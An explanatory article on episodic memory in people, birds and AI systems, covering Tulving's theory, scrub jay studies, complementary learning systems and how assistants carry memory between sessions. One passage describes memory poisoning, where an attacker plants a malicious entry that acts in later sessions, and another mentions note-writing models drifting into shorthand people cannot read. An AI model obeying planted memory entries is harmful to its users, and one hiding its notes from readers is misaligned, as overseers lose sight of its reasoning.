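# Episodic memory and streaming video as gaps in AI systems, and how tests of general intelligence measure them

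## What is episodic memory, and where could an AI system keep it?

Episodic memory is memory of specific events, including what happened, where, when and in what order. Psychologists have studied it in people and other animals for half a century. AI researchers took it up when they began to list what their systems still could not do. In 2023 Shane Legg of Google DeepMind named two human abilities that AI benchmarks did not measure, episodic memory and understanding video as it arrives. Both are relevant to the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Researchers have since proposed measures of AGI that define it more exactly.

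Episodic memory, the memory of particular events, differs from working, semantic and procedural memory. Suppose Tom meets a new colleague by the office coffee machine on Monday, and she introduces herself as Marta. He holds her name in mind for a few seconds so that he can say it back to her. This is working memory, the small amount of information that a person keeps in mind and uses at the moment. On Tuesday he sees her in the corridor and remembers their introduction by the coffee machine, which is episodic memory. A year later he knows her name but could not say when he learned it. The name is now part of his semantic memory, which is memory of facts and general knowledge not tied to a particular event. When he shakes her hand or types her name into an email, he uses procedural memory, the memory for skills. He learned both skills by practice and would struggle to put either into words.

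On Tuesday, Tom might greet Marta by name because he remembers being introduced to her on Monday, or he might know her name without remembering anything about Monday. A bystander would hear the same "Good morning, Marta" either way, which is a large part of why episodic memory is hard to test in people, birds or machines.

### Tulving's distinction

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. He defined episodic memory as the store of "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space. Semantic memory was "a mental thesaurus", a person's organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, with no record of how the person learned it. Philosophers had made similar distinctions before, and Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, point out that Tulving at first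 offered his as a "pre-theoretical position". He first claimed that the two were distinct systems, each able to work without the other, in a 1983 book, although he thought that in practice they interact almost all the time.

In the same book, Tulving withdrew his 1972 view that a long-used memory test, in which psychologists give people a list of words and ask for it again later, tests episodic memory. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, calls that view a mistake for two reasons. The experimenters asked what was on the list but hardly ever where or when a word had appeared. They also took a correct answer as proof that the person consciously recollected the word, but later research showed that people can answer correctly with no awareness of having met the word before. When people do have some awareness, they may recollect the moment itself or, like Tom on Tuesday, just know that the word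 was on the list.

In his later work, Tulving treats recollection as the essential part of episodic memory. He holds that episodic memory lets a person re-experience an event while aware that it belongs to their own past, and he calls this awareness "autonoetic", or self-knowing. It requires a self that remembers and a sense of time in which that self can travel back. He thinks it is probably unique to humans, and he supports his view with cases of amnesia in which patients lost it but kept most of their general knowledge. Other psychologists, whom Tulving cites at some length, regard episodic memory and general knowledge as different uses of a single memory system.

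Tulving's later definition is hard to use as a test. Only Tom can report whether he really goes back to Monday in his mind, and an animal cannot make such a report. A language model can easily produce the sentence "I remember meeting her", but this is weak evidence that it goes back to the meeting in its mind, because the human writing it learns from is full of people saying the same thing.

### What, where and when: the scrub jay experiment

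A behavioural alternative returns to the 1972 wording and leaves out conscious experience. An animal must show through its actions that it knows what happened, where and when. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson applied this test in 1998 to scrub jays, which cache food, meaning they hide it and return for it later. The jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but unlike peanuts, the worms rot.

One group of jays first learned from experience that worms go bad over about five days. Each bird then got a tray of sand with one half covered, and hid one of the two foods in the open half. After 120 hours it hid the other food in the other half, and 4 hours later it could search the whole tray. By then the worms were either 4 hours old and fresh or 124 hours old and rotten, depending on which food the bird had hidden first. Each trial used a new tray with its own surround of Lego bricks, so that a bird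 could not rely on a habit of searching left or right. On test trials, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand before the search, so that the birds could not see or smell any food.

After the short delay, 80% of these birds looked first on the worm side, but after the long delay all of them looked first on the peanut side. The experimenters used a second group to check whether jays simply forget worms faster than peanuts. During training, they replaced this group's worms with fresh ones before each search, so these birds had only ever recovered fresh worms. All of them went to the worm side first after both delays. The birds that switched sides must therefore have combined the kind of food, its place in the tray and the time since they hid it.

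This result comes from a small experiment, which began with 23 birds in three groups and left six out of the analysis because they did not store both foods. The birds also had only two places to search, which is a weakness because a bird that avoids one will go to the other whether or not it expects food there. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing, but only four of their 11 jays completed both tests, too few for conventional statistics to settle much.

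Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' memory "episodic-like", leaving open whether a jay relives anything. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) sets out the full criteria that grew from this work. An animal must recall the content of an event (what, where and when), hold these details together as a single representation, and use the memory flexibly, in ways not fixed when it formed. Scrub jays have met all three criteria in later experiments. For most other species, researchers have tested little beyond the content.

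Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, argues that knowing what happened, where and when is neither sufficient nor necessary for episodic memory. He knows what was signed in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, but has no episodic memory of it, and he may vividly remember meeting someone without knowing where or when. He thinks a better test is an unexpected question about something the subject had no reason to memorise, such as what a student ate for dinner last night. His laboratory tested pigeons this way. The birds first learned to peck a red or a green light to report which side they had just pecked. They then learned a different task, in which the side made no difference. When the red and green lights appeared unexpectedly during this second task, the pigeons reported the correct side over 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

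### Why a machine can take this test

Since the criterion concerns only behaviour, an experimenter can apply it to anything that takes in events and later acts or answers. The experimenter arranges an event, keeps a record of it, lets time pass, presents other material, and then compares the answer with the record. Burnell and colleagues take this approach to AI in general, with a framework that covers what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism. They describe episodic memory as the ability to keep track of information about specific events, including sights and sounds, the order of events and the positions of objects.

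In one sense, machines have already taken the test given to jays. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) translates the procedures of 28 published caching experiments into a form a computer can run, and tests simulated birds on them. Each simulated bird stores a link between the features of a hiding place and the food it put there. Over the following days, the model moves this link from one layer of its network to the next, so the link's position indicates the memory's age. If the bird then digs up a rotten worm, the model lowers the bird's preference for worms of that age, without any process that revisits the past. With as many simulated birds as there were real ones, the model reproduced the main statistical results in about half of the runs. With ten times as many, it did so in 85% to 90% of them.

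The model shows that a fairly simple mechanism can satisfy the what-where-when criterion, so meeting it is not evidence that a jay or a computer re-experiences events in the sense Tulving had in mind. This hardly matters for most practical purposes. Someone who asks an AI assistant what the client agreed to in last Thursday's meeting wants the right client, date and terms. Zentall's example about the Declaration of Independence matters more here, because a language model can give the date and place of many famous events from general knowledge. A test of its episodic memory therefore has to use events that it encountered once, after training.

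### The stages of memory, and how recall differs from learning

If Tom can't recall Marta's name on Tuesday, the fault may lie in encoding, storage or retrieval. Encoding is taking in the event, which a noisy coffee machine could have disrupted. Storage is keeping what he encoded. Retrieval is getting it back when he needs it, usually with the help of a cue such as Marta's face. Renoult and Rugg report Tulving's view that a stored trace becomes apparent only when it meets a suitable cue, so Tom may still have the name stored even if he can't recall it. If he immediately picks it out from a list of five, he had stored the name but failed to retrieve it.

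Memories need updating when the facts change. If Marta moves to another department in June, Tom has to replace what he knew about her desk, ideally without losing the memory that she once sat near the coffee machine. Human memory tends to blur old and new information, because remembering an event partly rebuilds it and can alter what the person stores afterwards. Burnell and colleagues also list forgetting among the abilities a system should have, since clearing out wrong or outdated material makes the rest easier to find.

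*Remembering the "when"* (Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to store when an event happened: as a timestamp, which stays the same however late the recall comes ("Monday 2 March"), or as an age, which changes as time passes ("yesterday", then "last week"). Either is enough for a jay that has to avoid old worms. A computer file usually carries a timestamp, and a system that reads it can work out the age only if it also knows today's date.

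Recall is also distinct from learning. Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring knowledge or skill and memory as retaining it, though they admit that the two are difficult to separate in a test. A system has a learning problem if it recalls its old facts perfectly but cannot take in a corrected one. If it takes in the correction on Monday and has lost it by Friday, the problem is memory. Zentall gives the example of a rat that pressed a lever for food yesterday and may know today that the lever brings food, yet not remember pressing it. Conversely, a chess player may be able to recite every game he has lost and still keep losing in the same way.

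### Weights, context window and external memory

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It receives its input as tokens, units such as a piece of a word or part of an image. A system built on such a model can hold information in three places, and the differences between them matter for a memory like Tom's.

The first place is the weights, the numbers in the network that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Writing to them is slow because training adjusts a very large number of weights by small amounts over many examples. For a large model this takes weeks or months, though a short extra round of training on new material can be much quicker. What the weights hold lasts until somebody trains the model again. They can hold a working knowledge of many languages and sciences, but nobody can read off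 a list of what they contain.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the model can take into account at once, and the text inside it is the context. If a user types that her new colleague is called Marta, the model can use the name in its next sentence without any change to its weights. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process. The system clears the context at the end of each session, which is one continuous run or conversation. According to Burnell and colleagues, many systems in early 2026 still learned only in training or in context, so they lost whatever a user had told them when the session ended, unless something else had saved it.

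External memory consists of notes, files or a database outside the model, which the system writes to and searches while it works. Saving a note takes about as long as saving any computer file. Notes last until someone deletes them, and the system can keep as many as its disks can hold. But the model can use a note only after the system has found it and copied it into the context window, so the usefulness of external memory is limited by how well the search finds the right note.

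Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on what AI agents need to work over long periods, rate human memory and these stores on five properties. The table below shows their ratings. For the weights, it covers efficient extra training on new material, and for external memory, it covers a plain text search over stored passages.

| | Lasts long term | Open to explicit reasoning | One exposure is enough | Specific to one event | Keeps the context (when, where, why) |
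|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Semantic memory | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Procedural memory | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Working memory | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weights | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Context window | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| External memory | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no |

On these ratings, the context window matches working memory exactly and the weights match semantic memory, but no single store matches episodic memory. Pink and colleagues therefore propose combining stores. The system would move events from the context window to external memory, retrieve them when a task requires them, and gradually incorporate what they have in common into the weights.

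The ratings for external memory date from February 2025 and describe methods that cut documents into passages and store them with little or no record of where they came from. The ratings depend a good deal on what the system writes down. A file with the line "colleague: Marta" records a fact but not an event. If the line also gives the date, the coffee machine and who else was standing there, a system that finds it can answer questions about what happened, where and when, including questions nobody had in mind at the time.

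## Why have researchers said that AI systems lack episodic memory?

Most people in Tom's place would remember Marta's name on Tuesday after hearing it once on Monday. Shane Legg used almost the same example in Dwarkesh Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast interview of October 2023. He said a complete system should be able to hear someone's name and remember it the next day, and also learn deeper patterns over a lifetime. He thought the language models of the time had no proper mechanism for remembering the name.

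### Legg's argument in 2023

Patel had asked what the usual benchmarks failed to measure. Legg said briefly that people can understand streaming video, and that the benchmarks left it out because they were for language models. He explained memory at greater length, by comparison with the brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds what a person has learned over years. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, sits between the cortex and working memory and learns specific things very rapidly. Legg told Patel that if he remembered any of their conversation the next day, it would be because of his hippocampus.

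Legg then looked for the same parts in a language model. The context window changes from moment to moment, like working memory. The weights change slowly over a long training run, like the connections between cells in the cortex. He found no equivalent of the hippocampus. Developers kept making context windows longer "to sort of compensate", but in his view this gave the models more working memory without supplying the missing part.

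Patel asked whether this was really a complaint about sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example. Legg replied that the two are closely related, since episodic memory helps people learn from few examples. Language models have some of this ability too, because they can use a fact as soon as it appears in the context. But Legg said they "miss something in the middle," between this immediate use of context and the training of their weights, which takes trillions of tokens.

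He expected the solution to involve a change in architecture, because recording a specific fact immediately and learning general patterns slowly are different optimisation problems. One system might conceivably do both, but the brain uses separate mechanisms, and he thought it made sense for AI to do the same. He saw no fundamental barrier and expected further research to solve the problems with memory, video and factual errors.

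A context window resembles working memory in how briefly it lasts, but much less in how much it holds. People can hold about seven digits in mind, while the context windows of 2026 hold a million tokens or more. Much of the later disagreement is about whether AI systems with such a large temporary store still lack episodic memory.

### Why a brain would need two learning systems

Legg's argument closely follows complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). They argued that it is hard for a single network both to record particular events quickly and to learn what many events have in common, because the two tasks need learning steps of different sizes.

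The conflict appears even in a learner that stores only one number, its estimate of how long Tom's bus takes, and moves that number towards the latest time after every trip. Suppose the estimate is 20 minutes and Tuesday's trip takes 60. If the learner moves the estimate a hundredth of the way, the result is 20.4 minutes, which is still a good guide to Wednesday's trip but doesn't record how long Tuesday's took. Moving it the whole way gives 60, which records Tuesday's time exactly but erases everything learned from earlier trips.

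Each number that a neural network adjusts during training helps store many things at once, so a large change made for one item can damage others. McClelland and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. The network learned quickly when trained on the penguin alone, but its knowledge of the other animals suffered. Mixing the penguin in with the old examples slowed the learning but did little harm to existing knowledge.

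In their theory, the hippocampus avoids the conflict by storing each event in its own sparse pattern of active cells. The patterns for two mornings at the same coffee machine overlap very little, so the brain can make the large changes needed to store one without spoiling the other. Later, particularly during sleep, the hippocampus repeatedly replays the stored events to the cortex, which can then learn gradually from an event that happened only once. Each replay makes only a small change and is mixed with other material, as the penguin was in the gentler form of training.

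Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), accepting that the cortex can learn quickly when new material fits existing knowledge. Part of their evidence came from *Schemas and Memory Consolidation* (2007), in which Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats where in an arena to find each flavour of food. They reported that the rats could then learn new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and remembered them even when the experimenters destroyed the hippocampus two days later. Kumaran and colleagues also proposed that replay can favour rewarding or surprising events, so the cortex does not simply learn from whatever happens most often.

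Other researchers doubt that the transfer is ever complete. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch, in *Memory consolidation, retrograde amnesia and the hippocampal complex* (1997), argued that detailed memories of particular episodes continue to depend on the hippocampus no matter how old they are. If they are right, an AI system with the same design would need to keep its store of events permanently, even after training its weights on those events.

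AI researchers borrowed ideas about memory from neuroscience long before they worried about the memory of chatbots. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and now runs Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus. In Y Combinator's April 2026 interview, *Demis Hassabis*, he recalled that DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games, learned partly by replaying its past play many times, an idea the company took from neuroscience. According to the introduction to a conversation with him published by McDowell (2026), he showed in his thesis work that patients with damage to the hippocampus had trouble imagining rich new scenes as well as recalling old ones, which suggests that it does more than record the past.

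### Five properties, and where each kind of store falls short

Legg gave his diagnosis in a few minutes of conversation. In February 2025, Pink and colleagues made a similar diagnosis and specified what was needed, using the five properties on which they rated each kind of memory store. They had in mind an agent that might help maintain Linux, which has more than 40 million lines of code and decades of discussion behind it. The agent would have to keep working without getting worse and without each new token requiring more computation than the last.

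That agent needs each of these properties. Its storage must be long-term because a decision from years ago may suddenly matter. It must be able to reason explicitly about its memories to answer direct questions about them. It must learn from a single exposure because many events happen only once. Each memory must be specific to one event, including the agent's own reasoning when it made an earlier choice. Each memory must also keep its context, partly because a detail of the context often triggers recall.

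The context window lacks only long-term storage, but researchers have found that hard to fix. If the system keeps everything, the amount of computation grows with the length of its history. If it compresses the history to a fixed size, it eventually loses details, and there is no way to predict which ones it will need. Pink and colleagues add that models often handle a text poorly when it is much longer than those they were trained on.

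Changes to a system's weights last, but the methods for making them do not preserve the event the system learned from. Ordinary extra training needs a set of examples, so one meeting with Marta would not be enough. Knowledge editing, which alters a single stored fact such as the name of a country's president, comes closer. Pink and colleagues write that it can learn from a single instance, although they mark it as failing that test in their table. Knowledge editing does not record how or when the system learned the fact, and a long series of edits can interfere with one another.

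External memory was rated "unclear" on single exposure and on specific events, partly because researchers had mostly not tested whether these systems could learn a particular event from one encounter. Stores that link their entries in a graph did slightly better on context than plain text search, though they recorded only a limited range of relationships. By these standards, external memory was the closest thing AI systems had to a hippocampus, but its main shortcoming was that it had no way to transfer stored information into the model's weights.

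Pink and colleagues considered two objections to their position. The first is that context windows will grow until nothing else is necessary. They answered that nobody can say in advance how far back an agent will need to look, and that very long contexts would either cost too much or depend on lossy compression. The second is that well-organised external memory will be enough. They answered that this memory would be expensive to store and would need some way of forgetting. This answer is weaker, because text takes up very little disk space and a system can delete old notes. Finding the right note among thousands is a more serious problem.

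### What Legg, Hassabis and Sutton said later

In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), Legg outlined a remedy in which new information might first go into a retrieval system ("episodic memory, if you like") and other processes might then train it into the underlying model over time. This is roughly how the hippocampus and cortex work together, and roughly what Pink and colleagues propose. Legg still saw no fundamental blockers.

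But his description of the problem had shifted. In 2023 his main example was remembering a specific thing the next day. Now he stressed continual learning, giving the example of a person who starts a new job without knowing everything and improves over time. His examples of weak vision had also changed. He spoke about reasoning over a scene, such as telling that a blue car is larger than a red one but further away, and did not mention live video.

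Hassabis told Y Combinator that putting everything into the context window was "duct tape", because the system then stores unimportant and mistaken information along with the rest. He would still find a perfect memory of tens of millions of tokens inadequate, because the system would have to search it for whatever matters to the current decision, and that search takes computation.

Live video fills a context window much faster than text does. Hassabis estimated that a million-token window would hold only about 20 minutes of video if a system recorded everything, which works out to more than 800 tokens a second. An office worker who read and wrote 30,000 tokens of text a day would take over a month to fill the same window. A long context is therefore a much better substitute for memory in a chatbot than in smart glasses meant to follow their owner's life for a month or two.

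In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis at Davos in January 2026, a week after Google released a feature that personalises its assistant. Hassabis called the feature "baby steps". He said that an assistant should ideally do more than hold its user's data in context. What it learns should change the model itself over time, he said, but nobody had yet worked out how to do this. He leaned towards thinking that AGI would need one or two more large breakthroughs, with continual learning and better memory among the candidates. By April he put the chance that AGI needed any big new idea at about 50-50.

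Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn from reward), objects to the term "continual learning". In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that "all learning is continual", so a separate name for it makes sense only in a field that has come to treat learning as a phase that ends. He and Javed, his former student, believe the world is far more complex than any agent, so what an agent learns is an approximation that it must keep correcting. Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

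He also calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new material, "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a stake in being right. A cure would remove one of the main reasons for a separate fast store, but it would not by itself give an agent a record of particular events. The learner that estimates Tom's bus times could keep improving for years without storing any single trip.

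### The case that long contexts and notes are enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that the missing piece is this important. In a February 2026 interview, he and Patel discussed whether continual learning is necessary. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentator's summary, reports his view that the question probably does not matter much, and that learning in context falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. His view that the context window already covers much of this middle ground directly contradicts Legg's 2023 argument, which compared the context window to working memory and identified a gap in the middle.

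In another interview that month, Amodei told Ross Douthat that continual learning might not be needed, and that leaving it out might be one way to make AI systems safe.

Notes could extend the same approach beyond what fits in one context. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on how AI memory might improve without theoretical breakthroughs, proposes training models to write notes and use them well. Developers would reward a model when its notes helped with later work and penalise it for length, so that the notes fit in the context. The essay warns that models might drift into a dense shorthand that people find hard to read. Its author had not tested this training.

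Some evidence suggests that the software around a model can make up for much of what the model lacks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the task. With an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, and no change to its weights, it scored 99.9%. But the adapter kept recent reasoning about the current task, which is much closer to Tom holding a name in mind than to him remembering it a year later.

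Astra's release also started the clearest public exchange about notes. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, disagreed in an article called "Write Things Down". He defines AGI as AI that learns continuously, and he had just seen a model fail to do so. While he was planning a home server in August, Anthropic's Claude kept misjudging the price of computer memory because its underlying model, Fable 5, had no knowledge of events after January. Claude also kept advising him to wait for prices to fall.

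The best counterexample Thompson could offer was Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool launched in early 2025, which wrote extensive notes in text files and read them back when it returned to a job. He called this a very crude form of memory that simulated continuous learning while the model itself did not change. He did not think it counted, but he added that this might not matter, because people also owe most of their progress to writing things down.

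Reece (2026), a software developer who replied on his blog on 8 September, accepted Thompson's definition but thought that the memory of language models was now so good that it was "almost indistinguishable from learning". His folder of notes written by OpenAI's Codex, another programming tool, had grown to 7 megabytes of small text files, and he was amazed at how much it knew. This is one satisfied user's impression, with no comparison against the same tool without its notes. At about four characters a token, 7 megabytes is about 1.75 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold. A tool with that many notes therefore depends on finding the right files, the drawback that Hassabis had pointed to in April.

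Thompson and Reece were partly talking about different abilities. Claude got prices wrong because its general knowledge was outdated, and a system that perfectly recalled every conversation with Thompson could still make that mistake. Reece was impressed by what a tool remembered about his own work. Notes can keep a name until the next day, which is what Legg asked for in 2023. They do less to meet Hassabis and Sutton's demand for a system that changes with what it experiences.

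### Forecasts for AGI

Despite these disagreements, Legg and Hassabis have both given dates for AGI, although they define it differently. Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to match what people can typically do. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He expected "full AGI", which would match even the most exceptional human achievements, three to six years after that. In the Google DeepMind interview itself, he guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away but said it could be one or five.

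Hassabis uses "AGI" for something closer to Legg's full version, a system with every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, and a year later, at Davos, he said five to ten. By April 2026 his estimate was around 2030, and later that year he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

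Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, finds such dates for AGI hard to reconcile with Hassabis's list of what is missing, which in January 2025 included long-term memory, reasoning and planning. Researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades, and Hassabis does not seem sure that the list is complete. Bouchard suggests asking forecasters about continual learning and the other missing abilities one at a time, and guesses that most people would then give later dates.

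## How do current systems carry information from one session to the next?

AI assistants in 2026 carry information from one conversation to the next, mostly without changing the model's weights. Software saves text during or after a session and later puts some of it back into the context window. The methods differ in what they save, when they save it and how they retrieve it.

Suppose Tom has mentioned his office to his AI assistant dozens of times. On 8 June he says he is leaving his office job to work night shifts at a hospital from 1 July. In September he asks whether his parking permit is still valid. The permit came with the office job, so the assistant needs that one sentence from June to answer well.

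### Keeping everything in the context

The simplest method is to save all conversations in full and put them in the context of the next one, so nobody has to predict which details will be needed later. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the basic set-up in its tests of whether systems improve with experience, and cuts the history only when it outgrows the context window.

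The model gets at Tom's sentence through attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones. In every layer of the network, the model computes a key and a value for each token, both of them lists of numbers. The key determines which later tokens will draw on this one, and the value holds the information they get. For each new token the model also computes a query, q, and compares it with every stored key, k, to get a weight:

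wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Repeating this over many layers lets the model connect the permit with the office and the office with the sentence about leaving it. But the weights add up to one, so a single mention of the hospital shares that total with dozens of mentions of the office, and can have too little effect on the answer even though it is in the context.

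To avoid recomputing the keys and values for every new token, the system keeps them in a store called the key-value cache. Its size is:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of its keys and values. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, it needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, for each token. A million tokens need about 328 gigabytes, more than four times the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100 chip. The same tokens saved as plain text would take up about 4 megabytes.

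Developers have several ways to shrink the cache. The table applies three of them to this model, one after another.

| Design | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Each of 64 query heads has its own keys and values | 2,621 GB |
| Groups of eight query heads share keys and values, leaving 8 key-value heads | 328 GB |
| Each number takes one byte instead of two | 164 GB |
| Three in every four layers keep only the last 4,096 tokens | 41 GB |

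The worked example already includes the savings from sharing keys and values. The other two savings have drawbacks. One-byte numbers are less precise, and by September the restricted layers can no longer access Tom's sentence from June, so only the remaining 20 layers can use it directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses another technique, in which the model stores one compressed list per layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

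Doubling the context doubles the number of keys each new token must be compared with, and roughly quadruples the attention computation needed to read the whole history from the start. A provider can save the key-value cache and reuse it when a later request begins with exactly the same text. This avoids rereading that text, but the provider still has to store the cache.

A user's emails and photos alone often exceed Gemini 3's million-token context window "by orders of magnitude", according to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper (Venkatachary, 2026). Personal assistants therefore have to select or compress this data.

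### Compaction

In compaction, when a conversation nears the model's context limit, the harness prompts the model to summarise it, replaces the old text with the summary and carries on. Asawa and colleagues note that the programming tools Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. A 2,000-token summary of a 200,000-token conversation is 1% of the original length.

A summary might reduce Tom's sentence to "User is moving to a hospital job." If the summary also mentions where the permit came from, a system can use it to answer the question about the permit, but not to work out whether Tom was still at the office on 25 June or that he sleeps in the mornings. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information across sessions, that a summary can do well on tests of overall recall and still lack the exact date or identifier that a later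 action needs.

Summaries also tend to lose their sources. Once several conversations have become one paragraph, the system may be unable to tell whether Tom had accepted the job or was only thinking about it. The next compaction works from this paragraph, so a mistake in it is permanent unless the software has kept the original transcripts.

A cruder way to save space is to delete old material without summarising it. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports tests in which software deleted reasoning and tool output, such as the results of commands, from the contexts of two programming agents. When the material stayed in the context for a while before deletion, the agents solved significantly fewer tasks in 5 of 42 evaluations, but their runs became significantly longer in 21. With immediate deletion, which meant that an agent never saw the results of its own commands, those numbers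 rose to 19 and 34. The longer runs after delayed deletion suggest that an agent can often make up for lost memory by doing extra work, which a benchmark that counts only solved tasks would not measure.

### Notes that the model writes itself

A model can also keep notes by calling a tool, which means producing a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. On 8 June it might call the tool to add a line to a file about Tom: "8 June 2026: leaving the office, starts night shifts at a hospital on 1 July." At the start of the next session, the software puts the file, or a list of files, into the context. Anthropic sells developers a memory tool of this kind, and they provide the storage, which can be ordinary files, a database or cloud storage.

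Asawa and colleagues tested a very simple version, a notepad that the model updated at each turn and the system inserted in full at the start of the next step. This avoids failed searches because the model doesn't need to search, but the notepad has to stay short.

A model that keeps notes loses facts mainly when writing them. If someone mentions Tom's new job in passing in June, the model has to recognize that the remark is worth saving. Even if it saves the remark, it may omit the date or leave an old note, "Tom works at an office", in another file. Without dates, a model that reads both notes in September has to guess which is current.

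Notes can also carry harmful text into later sessions. Ding and colleagues point out that a false or malicious entry that an attacker gets into an agent's memory during an ordinary session may take effect long after that session ends. Checking the later conversation for attacks does not help, because the harmful text is already in memory.

### Retrieval

Retrieval searches a large store and copies only the best matches into the context. The software first splits old conversations into passages, of a few hundred tokens each for example. A separate neural network then computes an embedding for each passage, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and its training makes passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When Tom asks his question, the same network embeds the question, and the software measures how close it is to each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

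similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and p that of a passage. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. The software inserts the top few passages into the context, and the model uses them to answer. Asawa and colleagues tested Mem0, a system that extracts short memories from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones for the next step.

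This takes very little storage. An embedding of a thousand numbers at 2 bytes each takes 2 kilobytes, whereas a 300-token passage in the key-value cache of the model described above would take about 98 megabytes.

The weakness is that the event Tom needs may not resemble his question. His sentence in June mentioned a hospital and night shifts but not parking. The passages closest to "Is my parking permit still valid?" are the ones in which he applied for the permit and complained about the office garage. If these fill the top ten places, the model receives passages about a permit that runs until December and nothing to show that Tom has left, so it will probably tell him that the permit is valid. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark for memories that are "logically critical but semantically distant from the query".

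Splitting text into passages can also separate related facts. If Tom named the hospital in one message and wrote "I got it! I start on 1 July" in the next, the two messages may end up in different passages, and the second won't include where he starts. Sometimes there is also no question to search with. A helpful assistant would remind Tom in late June to hand back his permit, although he hasn't asked about it. Ding and colleagues describe TriggerBench, a test of such unprompted recall, on which performance falls severely as the context grows.

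Better search helps with some of this. A model that can search several times may infer that a permit depends on an employer and then look up Tom's job. Other systems store facts in a graph with the dates when each was true, so that "works at the office" ends on 30 June and "works at a hospital" begins on 1 July. But a person or the system still has to detect that the first fact is no longer true.

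### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

The main consumer products combine these methods. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, which the system added to only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else. In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and updates what ChatGPT stores about the user without waiting for a request. OpenAI found that this version did not work well enough to replace the list. A more capable version followed in June 2026, and users can switch back to the old list.

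Dreaming also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Likewise, a note that Tom will start at a hospital should become one that he has worked there since July 2026. These revisions address a common failure, in which a saved note was true when the system wrote it but has since become false. OpenAI reports that the new version is better at recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time, but it used its own tests, whose examples closely resemble the ones it advertises.

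According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in October 2026, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved facts, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It does not keep every detail, and ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave out things that still influence answers. A user could read a fact there and still not know whether another source contradicts it.

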